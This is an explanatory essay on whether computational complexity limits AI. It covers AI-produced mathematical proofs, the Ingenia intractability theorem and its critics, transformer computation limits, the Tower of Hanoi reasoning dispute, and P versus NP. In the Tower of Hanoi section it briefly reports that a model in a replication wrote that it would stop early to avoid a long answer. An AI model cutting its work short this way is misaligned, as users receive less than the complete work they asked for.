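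The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claimed results a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about the limits of approximation, and a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had not confirmed either result at the time.

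OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that others needed correcting because mistakes invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

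On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Inc. Russia reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are checking that proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. The table gives each result's latest reported status as of late November 2026.

| Result | Proof in Lean | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture | Yes | Bloom counts the problem as solved |
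| Five Erdős problems from Epoch's runs | Yes | Bloom has written informal explanations |
| Ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August | Yes | No peer review when announced |
| Navier–Stokes problem | Yes, but it differs from the written proof | Mathematicians believe the written proof is correct |
| The 719 remaining manuscripts | About 42 percent of the main results | Patchy, with some corrections |
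| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Yes | Review by three specialists under way |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | None reported | Written proof is public |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of a Millennium problem | None public | Five physicists hold the unpublished 1,147-page proof |

### From arbitrary statements to chosen questions

None of these results contradicts the theorems that Dean and Naibo cite. There are infinitely many mathematical statements, and solving any number of them does not produce a procedure that decides them all. But Dean and Naibo's conclusion is also a forecast about the questions mathematicians ask, so solutions to those questions can be evidence against it.

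The argument's second step connects the theorems to the forecast by assuming that the complexity of deciding provability accurately measures how hard it is to find proofs. But the theorems are about arbitrary statements, nearly all of which nobody will ever write down. Mathematicians choose their questions, and nobody has proved that the ones they choose are as hard as the worst case. Rabin had made the same unproven assumption when he wrote "almost always".

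Dean and Naibo acknowledge that "naturally occurring open questions" might be easier or harder than arbitrary ones, and they consider this important. For example, they note that a special test makes it much quicker to check whether a number is prime if it is one less than a power of two. They say they would doubt the relevance of their own argument if the questions people care about turned out to be much easier than the worst case. They add that it would matter a great deal if computers had already resolved a longstanding open question, and in 2024 they could say that none had.

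By that standard, the results from 2026 count against the forecast. The unit-distance result alone does so, because an AI system resolved a longstanding open question with a formal proof. The five solutions from Epoch's runs are further strong evidence, because Bloom chose the problems in advance and nobody guided the model.

AI also went beyond the simple logical form that Dean and Naibo had expected. One of the statements Astra proved is the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which specifies how many links guarantee that a network contains every tree of a given size. For trees with four points, any network with more links than points must contain both a four-point path and a star with three arms. The full conjecture covers trees and networks of every size, so a program could check examples forever without proving it.

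A program can get around this by searching for a proof instead of an example, since a successful search confirms the statement "there is a proof of this conjecture." Dean and Naibo also saw this possibility, but thought it had limited significance because finding proofs of more complex statements seemed too challenging for the automated provers of the time.

A defender of the forecast could say that AI has solved only the easy questions. Bloom's list is partial evidence against this, because he judged the problems difficult before anyone solved them. However, he and Adamczewski warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. The 51 conjectures still open at the end of October may need ideas further from anything in the literature. To settle this, someone would have to measure how difficult open questions are before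 they are solved. Dean and Naibo call for a theory of such difficulty, which they name "natural case complexity", and say they know of no systematic attempt at one.

The October manuscripts are weaker evidence about the questions mathematicians choose, because the model may have posed some of the problems itself. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect this, since some problems were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when asked.

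Another possible defence is that a proof nobody understands does little for mathematics. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. But Dean and Naibo define the task as finding out whether a statement follows from the axioms, and an unreadable proof does that. The complaint is an objection to treating proof as the main goal. Adamczewski and Bloom likewise note that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find good ones, which is often the harder part of research.

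### The cost of each solved problem

Even if AI can solve many of the questions mathematicians care about, combinatorial explosion could still make solutions expensive to find. Epoch spent more than $220,000 on all its attempts with Astra, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, so roughly 98 percent of the money went on failed attempts.

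OpenAI has not published comparable figures. It said that each of its ten results from August cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. For the October manuscripts, OpenAI said that ChatGPT Pro spent an average of about three hours thinking per result. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company released neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. The Navier–Stokes proof reportedly took a large number of AI agents and millions of dollars in computing.

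In Epoch's runs, the total number of solved problems rose from two to five as spending rose from about $20,000 to more than $220,000. This is only weak evidence of steeply diminishing returns, because the extra attempts varied in budget and set-up and there were too few solutions to establish a trend. Two months later, at least 12 more of the problems had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's newer model. Nobody outside the company knows what those solutions cost, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from more computing.

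Researchers who study SAT solvers can lengthen a circuit one step at a time and measure how the running time grows. Open conjectures have no such scale of size or difficulty, so the present figures cannot show whether the resources needed to find proofs rise gently or exponentially as the questions get harder.

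## Whether learning a human-level system is itself intractable

Training a language model is itself a search through an enormous number of possible settings for the network's parameters. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that their Ingenia theorem proves this search intractable when the goal is a human-like mind. They named it after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build such a mind by machine learning under ideal conditions.

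### The AI-by-Learning problem

Dr. Ingenia can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, both written as strings of bits, with s at most n bits long. In situation s, a person might show any behaviour from a set B_s, a subset of the set B of all possible behaviours. The data are free and contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet.

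Her task is to find a program A, of length at most K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour would pass as human, so the program only has to beat random choice by the margin ε(n). The margin must be non-negligible, meaning at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large enough. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, a margin of one in a million is enough. The learning method may also fail most of the time, as long as its probability of success is non-negligible.

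Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately chose such an undemanding task. If even this task is intractable, they reason, real engineers with messy data and more ambitious goals must face a problem at least as hard. They also let Dr. Ingenia consider only programs that run in polynomial time, so the difficulty is in finding the program rather than running it.

### From a fast learner to a contradiction

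The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives a source of examples (x, y), in which x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a size k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

- Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
- No program of size at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−a)), where a is a constant between 0 and 1.

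With a = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the best short program in the second case beats a coin toss by at most 8 × 10^−31, which is too small to detect. The solver only has to decide which case holds, and the two cases are almost as different as they can be, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this task is NP-hard. Roughly speaking, he encrypts the labels so that a short program can predict them only if it contains the solution to a hard problem.

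Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. She treats each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, so that random choice is right half the time, and sets K equal to k.
2. She runs her method on examples from the source, and it returns a program no longer than k.
3. She tests the program on fresh examples and counts the right answers.
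4. She repeats this a polynomial number of times and keeps the program with the best score.
5. She answers "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

If a perfect program exists, each run has some probability of producing a good one. Even if that probability is only 1 percent, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no short program beats chance, no number of runs can produce one. Repeated runs of Dr. Ingenia's method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, with a tiny risk of error. Nearly all theorists believe this is impossible, even for algorithms that use randomness, and if they are right, her method cannot exist.

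### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may impress people but does not capture human behaviour even approximately. They say the same of systems meant to reproduce a single broad capacity such as language or reasoning. In their view, building a mind piece by piece would not help, because fast ways of making the pieces and joining them would together be a fast way of making the whole. They find support in studies where AI systems seemed human-like until researchers tested them more rigorously.

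Two members of the group, van Rooij and Guest, have since presented the argument to psychologists. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they warn against mistaking AI systems for minds or theories of the mind, and predict that the sun will die out before machine learning produces artificial general intelligence.

That prediction requires a running time for problems of a particular size, which the theorem, like other NP-hardness results, does not give. The 2024 paper also says that AI will be wrong in exponentially many situations, but this is compatible with a very low error rate. About 10^301 situations can be encoded in 1,000 bits, so a system that erred once in a billion would still be wrong in about 10^292 of them.

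### Guerzhoy's objection

The second step of the reduction has a more serious problem. In this step, the learning method receives Hirahara's encrypted labels in place of records of human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on those labels, in which case the reduction would not work.

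The appendix to the 2024 paper closes this gap by requiring the method to work "regardless of the distribution". But the theorem then shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern an efficient process could generate. Guerzhoy says this has been well known, at least in outline, since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning theory. Human behaviour is a single, highly structured distribution. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. Guerzhoy compares concluding from the theorem that human behaviour is hard to learn with calling a particular logical formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, without checking whether that formula is easy.

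His test case is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a program must sort into 1,000 categories. The proof does not depend on the data being about people. Anyone could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet" throughout and conclude that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, even though neural networks have classified them well since 2012.

Guerzhoy anticipates the objection that ImageNet has a fixed size, while intractability concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. The reply uses a simpler task, learning to separate images whose average brightness is above 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from those below it. This task is easy at any size, but the same substitution would "prove" it intractable too.

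He also rejects the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty real engineers face. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data, but they made it harder by requiring her method to work on every distribution. Nobody has shown that the resulting task is easier overall than learning from people.

The definition's low standard is another reason for doubt. Suppose behaviours are strings of 100 bits, and that a million of them would pass as human in each situation. Random choice would succeed about once in 10^24 tries. A program that always answered "I don't know", and passed as human once in a thousand situations, would beat random choice by a margin of nearly 0.001. If it kept that success rate as situations grew longer, this useless program would satisfy the formal definition. Chance is very easy to beat when the labels record what people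 do, even though it is extremely hard to beat when the labels are encrypted. The 2024 paper's claim that present AI systems do not meet even this low standard is therefore almost certainly wrong.

### Attempts to save the argument

Van Rooij and colleagues place one restriction on the data, that a polynomial-time process could have generated them, and Guerzhoy says they treat it as significant. The assumption is reasonable for people, but it doesn't exclude Hirahara's labels or strings of gibberish that no person would produce. The main text of their 2026 article restates the theorem's conclusion and adds no argument on this point. Guerzhoy's objection has appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

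A more promising repair relies on the generality of human thought. With pen and paper, a person can in principle carry out any algorithm, including one that encrypts messages, so human behaviour might contain patterns as hard to learn as Hirahara's. Guerzhoy doubts that people really carry out arbitrary algorithms, because their working memory is limited and they mostly use known procedures. The learning problem may also become easier if the data include the intermediate steps people write down.

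If the data leave out those steps, some behaviour becomes impossible to predict, such as messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key used only once. But another person couldn't predict these messages either, so a machine's failure to do so would not make it less human-like. The definition also averages over all situations, so a few unlearnable ones would not stop a program from beating chance overall.

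Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues wrote earlier, in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (2014), that a natural response to an NP-hard theory of a mental ability is to revise the theory until it is tractable, because people evidently exercise the ability in seconds or minutes. Someone could revise AI-by-Learning in the same way, by adding what is known about the structure of human behaviour to its definition, and then ask whether the problem is still hard. Guerzhoy thinks a proof that it is hard would need an exact definition of "human-like" and would have to allow for learning methods whose inductive bias suits the data. He does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable.

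Guerzhoy's appeal to evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) is less convincing. He argues that if producing beings with human-level language is intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. But evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, so the Ingenia theorem doesn't apply to it. Intractability is also a claim about how difficulty grows with problem size, which a single success at one size doesn't contradict. Human evolution does show that some physical process can produce such minds, though it took billions of years and we have no instructions for repeating it.

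Even if the theorem were repaired, it would apply only to imitating people. AlphaZero does not play chess as people do, yet it beats every human player. An AI could likewise be far more capable than people at many tasks without being human-like in van Rooij and colleagues' sense.

### Earlier proofs that learning is hard

Theorists proved that training neural networks is hard long before the networks became useful. Blum and Rivest's proof about a network with two hidden units uses a problem like deciding whether a host can seat guests at two tables so that no club has all its members at the same table. This problem is NP-complete when clubs can share members.

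The puzzle translates into a network with one input for each guest. The network must accept the empty list and any list that contains exactly the members of one club, and reject any list with a single guest. A few extra examples force the output unit to accept only when both hidden units do. For each guest, at least one hidden unit must then reject the list containing only that guest, and the host can seat the guest at the table matching that unit. Each hidden unit adds up weights, so if it rejects every member of a club individually, it also rejects the whole club. The network can therefore fit the examples only if the guests can be seated so that every club is split between the tables.

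People kept training neural networks despite the theorem, partly because nobody has to use such a small network. Blum and Rivest described a case in which a more powerful representation makes training easier. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant had found a clear example in 1988. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant meets every condition on at least one of three lists. Finding a rule of that form from past decisions is NP-hard. But every such rule can be rewritten as a set of clauses that must all hold, each requiring at least one of three conditions, one from each list. A program can start with all possible clauses, whose number grows only as n^3, where n is the number of possible conditions, and delete each one that a successful applicant fails. It quickly learns to predict the bank's decisions, though its rule may be much longer than the original three lists.

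The size limit K matters in the Ingenia theorem for a similar reason. Even when no program of size k beats chance, a longer one might, and a learner allowed to return it would give Dr. Ingenia the wrong answer in step 5. It is a long-standing open question whether learning remains NP-hard when the learner may return any program of polynomial size. In practice, developers routinely train networks much larger than the task seems to require.

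Cryptography gives hardness results that hold whatever the size or form of the learned program. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Valiant proved that if ciphers such as RSA are secure, no efficient method can learn every function that a small network with a few layers can compute. RSA has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt messages, and a secret key for decrypting them. An attacker can make unlimited training examples by encrypting random messages and labelling each result with one bit of the original message. A small program that contains the secret key can predict this bit perfectly, but a learner that predicted it better than chance for new messages would break the cipher. In 2006 Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov extended such results to networks with a single hidden layer, using a different family of ciphers.

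These theorems have had little bearing on speech, images or text, which nobody designed to hide their patterns.

### What theory explains about gradient descent

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. The program calculates whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the network's error, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. The procedure is not guaranteed to reach a good solution, because it could get stuck at a point where every small change raises the error.

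Gradient descent succeeds partly because networks are large. Since 2018 several groups have proved that it can fit any ordinary set of training examples perfectly if the network is wide enough. In these proofs each parameter barely changes from its random starting value, and the network behaves almost like a much simpler linear model. But the proofs usually require networks far wider than those in use, and they leave out how networks develop new internal features, which seems to matter a great deal in practice.

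A learning system must also generalise to new examples, not just fit the ones it was trained on. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 random labels, and standard networks still learned them almost perfectly. Those networks could not predict random labels for new images, but with the true labels the same training methods produced networks that classified new images well. The size of a network therefore cannot explain why it generalises. The explanation must involve both the data and the inductive bias of the training. The preference for simplicity that Goldblum and colleagues measured is probably part of it.

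Theorists understand some of the failures of gradient descent better than its successes. Suppose each example is a string of n bits, and its label says whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Any two choices of positions give the same label for exactly half of all strings, so a guess that is wrong about one position scores no better than a random guess. The error therefore gives gradient descent almost no indication of which way to move, and for large hidden sets it takes exponential time. Yet a program that treats the examples as linear equations can find the positions quickly from slightly more than n examples.

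Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all modern AI, can fail to learn even a simple pattern. No existing theory can predict from a new dataset whether gradient descent will learn the pattern in it. Developers instead train small networks and extrapolate the results to larger ones, which predicts average error much better than any particular ability.

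## Whether a language model's computation per token limits it

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token, and theorists have worked out much of what this limit implies. Some critics argue that it would make even a perfectly trained model fail at hard tasks. But the limit applies only to single steps, because a model that writes out intermediate steps does another round of computation for every token.

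### A fixed amount of work for each token

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of d numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token draw on information from earlier tokens, and a further calculation updates each list. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks a token, adds it to the input and runs again.

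Attention compares tokens in pairs, so processing N tokens takes roughly N² × d operations, where d is the model's dimension. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) treat this as a limit on what a language model can do. They found that a small Llama model performs exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token input, whether the input asks it to explain renewable energy or solve an equation. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in substantially less. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model given a task that requires more computation than its limit will unavoidably "hallucinate", a term they use broadly enough to include answers that are right by accident.

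The hierarchy theorem is sound, but the paper's examples don't reach the limit of about N²·d operations per token. The usual method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. A prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴. For n = 100, the task needs one million multiplications, and the model has at least 400 million operations available, even before multiplying by d. The model also runs again for each of the 10,000 numbers in the answer.

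They also argue that one AI agent cannot reliably check another's work. Their example is confirming that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest, which takes about 10^17 comparisons if the checker uses no bounds or shortcuts. But a checker can use Bellman's method, which finds the shortest tour of 20 cities in under half a second. Also, for any problem in NP, a correct solution is by definition quick to check.

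### What fits into a single pass

A transformer is limited more by how many steps it can perform in sequence than by its total number of operations. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a prompt lists a long series of swaps. A person can follow the ball one swap at a time, but a transformer that must answer immediately can perform only as many steps in sequence as it has layers, however long the list is.

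Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC0. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates can solve, where each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold. The proof assumes that the length of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Real models are more limited, because their numbers have a fixed length.

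If TC0 is as small as theorists believe, no fixed transformer can solve every cup puzzle in a single pass, or always determine in one pass whether a fact follows from a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C". Merrill and Sabharwal attribute this weakness to the way transformers process all the tokens of a text in parallel, which is also what makes them practical to train on a huge scale.

The theorem applies only to inputs above some length, and that length may be very large. For example, a network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. If each layer did one round, 60 layers would be enough for about 10^18 swaps. No comparable shortcut is known for chains of deductions. Merrill and Sabharwal also state that their result does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as language models normally do when they write.

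### Written steps as added computation

If a model writes down the ball's position after each swap, each step is easy because it needs only the last position and the next swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much such intermediate steps add to what a transformer can compute.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can then solve, under standard conjectures |
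|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Little more, and still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Proportional to n | Any task that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

To prove the results in the last two rows, they showed how to set a transformer's parameters so that it imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's position, then uses attention to retrieve the last symbol written there. A computation of t steps therefore takes t tokens. Conversely, an ordinary computer can reproduce t steps of a transformer in roughly t² + n² steps, so a transformer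 that generates polynomially many tokens can't do more than polynomial-time computation.

The construction uses an idealised form of attention and slightly changes the standard design. Even so, it undermines one of Sikka and Sikka's two reasons for doubting that "reasoning" models, which write at length before answering, escape the limit they describe. Each token does still involve the same bounded operation, as they say, but a long computation can consist entirely of small operations. The theorem does not resolve their other objection, that many tasks would need more tokens than a model's token budget allows.

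Tests of models that must answer immediately suggest the limit on a single pass matters in practice. *Think Fast* (2026) reports scores on six sets of puzzles that models answered without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4, from 2023, averaged about 12 percent, and GPT-5.5 about 19 percent. Over the same three years, models that could write out their reasoning went from failing at olympiad mathematics to proving open conjectures.

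Harder tasks still require more written steps, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites lower bounds on the number required for various natural problems. If the best algorithm for a problem takes 2^n steps, a transformer that carries it out in writing needs about that many tokens. Training may also fail to find the parameter setting that the theorem proves exists, just as gradient descent fails to find hidden odd-or-even patterns that a small program could represent.

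### Calls to other programs

A language model can also write a program and have a computer run it, so the model needs only enough tokens to describe the method. Sikka and Sikka accept that a language model combined with other systems or other models can do more than one model alone.

This arrangement also helps with checking. For example, an ordinary program verified GPT-6 Astra's proofs about Erdős conjectures, so nobody had to rely on the model to check its own work. External programs are still subject to complexity theory. A model that calls a SAT solver will fail on formulas that are too hard for the solver, unless it finds a better method.

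### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), reporting experiments that many people took as proof that reasoning models do not really reason. The experiments used four puzzles whose size could be increased one unit at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2^n − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023 moves and 20 need 1,048,575.

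The researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, analysing 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. The models had to list every move without using tools, and a simulator checked the list. On easy puzzles, versions without a long reasoning stage did at least as well as the reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight discs. Near that point the models also began to reason at less length, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method made no meaningful difference.

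Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he says Claude Opus largely wrote. His decisive objection concerned another of the puzzles, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the Apple team had counted the models' failures on those sizes.

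His objection about output limits was weaker. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 discs, and by his own corrected figures the models failed well below that number. He then suggested that the models were cutting their answers short, and cited a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid a long answer. But Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move in the eight-disc puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that was only stopping early would not make an illegal move first. In their revised paper, they dropped the impossible river crossings and the towers of more than 12 discs but kept their conclusions.

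Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs. They wrote correct programs in under 5,000 tokens, whereas a full list of moves would take about 330,000. He ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues defended their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam, in which the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see the student's working. The ban is reasonable for studying how models reason, but it makes the experiment a poor guide to what an AI system with a computer can do.

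### Long answers and hard searches

The Tower of Hanoi has a long solution but requires no search. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disc to the next peg, always cycling in the same direction. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. A model can therefore have the correct method and still fail by making one mistake in a long list of moves, which would explain why supplying the method didn't help.

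Small error rates matter a great deal in such a list. The table assumes that slips are independent and that nothing corrects them.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect list if 99.9% of moves are right | If 99.99% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically none | 3.8% |

However, a constant rate of slips does not fully explain the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time. If it solved that puzzle 95 percent of the time and slipped at a constant rate per move, it should have solved the eight-disc puzzle about 66 percent of the time, but it hardly ever did. It also made its first error within 50 moves with 12 discs, although it got through more than 100 moves with ten.

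Breaking the task into stages did not solve the problem either. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, and it still failed from about eight discs upward. Two copies of the model in dialogue did worse, often going back and forth without making progress. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found a similar collapse with ten discs, even when the prompt included an explicit algorithm. The discs were relabelled at random to prevent models from reciting a memorised solution.

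Correcting errors after every single move worked far better. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 discs, all 1,048,575 moves, using the small model GPT-4.1 mini. Each call to the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to produce one move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and it repeated the call until one answer was k = 3 votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the vote picks the right one with probability

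1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, and the whole run succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run would be less than 1 in 10^455. The model's error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of discs grew. This suggests that much of the trouble in the other experiments came from working through an ever longer text, not from the difficulty of the moves. The method requires someone to divide the task into steps where the model's most common answer is right, and here people supplied both the steps and the strategy.

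River-crossing puzzles can have short solutions that are hard to find. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution takes 197 crossings but repeats one pattern, in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. The model struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, which needs only 11 crossings but leaves very few safe choices. Lawsen noted a similar mismatch between length and difficulty in the Apple team's block-stacking puzzle. The prompt required a solution with the fewest moves, which is NP-hard to find, although the simulator accepted any valid solution.

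Newer models still show the collapse when they work without tools. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They interpret an abrupt fall as a sign of brittle pattern matching because they expect genuine reasoning to degrade gradually. That inference fails for the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so even a tiny, constant error rate per move makes accuracy drop steeply.

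Some of their other puzzles test search better, because the answer can be hard to find without being long. A completed Sudoku grid always has 81 digits, and a solution to a satisfiability formula is one true or false value for each variable. Voting on each step can prevent mistakes in carrying out a known method, but it does not shorten the search when the method takes exponential time.

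## What P versus NP would and would not decide

P versus NP is the question of whether some efficient method could solve every Sudoku or satisfiability puzzle, however large. Adams's claim that hard problems will confine an AI assumes that the answer is no. But the practical consequences depend mainly on how long the best algorithm takes at realistic sizes and how hard typical instances are, and neither answer would determine these.

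### If P differs from NP

If P differs from NP, every algorithm for an NP-complete problem either takes more than polynomial time on some instances or gets some of them wrong. People face the same limit, as Aaronson points out, so it gives neither people nor machines an advantage.

The limit also allows very fast algorithms. For example, n^(ln ln n) grows faster than any polynomial because its exponent keeps rising, but at n = 10,000 the exponent is only about 2.2. At a billion steps a second, an algorithm with that running time would handle an instance of that size in under a second.

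A proof that P differs from NP would also surprise few people. The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled researchers and others on the question three times and published the latest results in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019). Of 116 people who answered, 94 thought such a proof would have no big effect on practical computing. One of them, Hal Gabow, remarked that people had already put their faith in P ≠ NP.

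### If P equals NP and the algorithm is fast

Suppose someone finds an algorithm that decides satisfiability in about n^2 steps. It outputs only yes or no, but a program can use it to find solutions. The program uses the algorithm to check whether the formula still has a solution if the first variable is true. It sets that variable to true if so and false if not, then moves on to the next variable. For a formula with 1,000 variables, about 1,000 runs of the algorithm replace a search through 2^1000 assignments. By Cook's theorem, the same approach works for every problem in NP.

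One such problem is finding proofs of limited length. Aaronson describes a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann how quickly a machine could determine whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. Gödel wrote that if the time grew only like n or n^2, machines could completely replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. If the search took n^2 steps, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 17 minutes to find a proof of a million symbols or establish that none exists. If it found neither a proof nor a disproof of that length, mathematicians would have little reason to keep thinking about the statement.

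Learning from examples would become easier too. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) imagined giving a computer a set of cases with a human expert's answers and asking for the simplest program that reproduces the answers. Deciding whether a program of at most k bits can do this within a set time is a problem in NP, because a computer can check any proposed program by running it. Repeating this with different values of k finds the shortest program. Impagliazzo thought that computers could learn English grammar this way from correct and incorrect sentences, as well as what kind of informal proof mathematicians accept. The Ingenia theorem would not apply, since it assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm.

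Language models have since learned English grammar, and AI systems have proved open conjectures, without a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) also listed protein folding among the problems that P = NP would make more tractable, but AlphaFold 2 had already learned to predict many protein structures. So although a fast algorithm would be enough for much of what Impagliazzo described, some of it did not require one.

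If P equaled NP, cryptography would suffer most. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Kabanets and Andrews, 2011) explains that a computer could then efficiently reverse any function that is quick to compute. Finding an input x that produces a given output y is a problem in NP, because checking x takes only one run of the function. In public-key cryptography, a program computes the public key from secret random bits. An attacker could find bits that produce the same public key and use them to read messages or forge signatures. A random key that is as long as the message and used only once would remain secure, because every possible message fits the encrypted text equally well.

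### What a fast algorithm would not supply

The shortest program that fits some data can still be wrong about new cases. There are about 2^10,000 programs of 10,000 bits, so with too few examples one of them will fit by luck. With about 700,000 independent examples, we can be 99 percent sure that any program of that length that fits them all is wrong on less than 1 percent of similar cases. A faster search cannot produce those examples if each one requires a medical trial.

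The algorithm also needs a test of success that a computer can run. Aaronson compares P = NP to a world in which anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could compose one. For a computer to do this, someone would have to write that appreciation as a program or have a program learn it from examples. If the test were flawed, the search might return a piece that passed it but sounded terrible.

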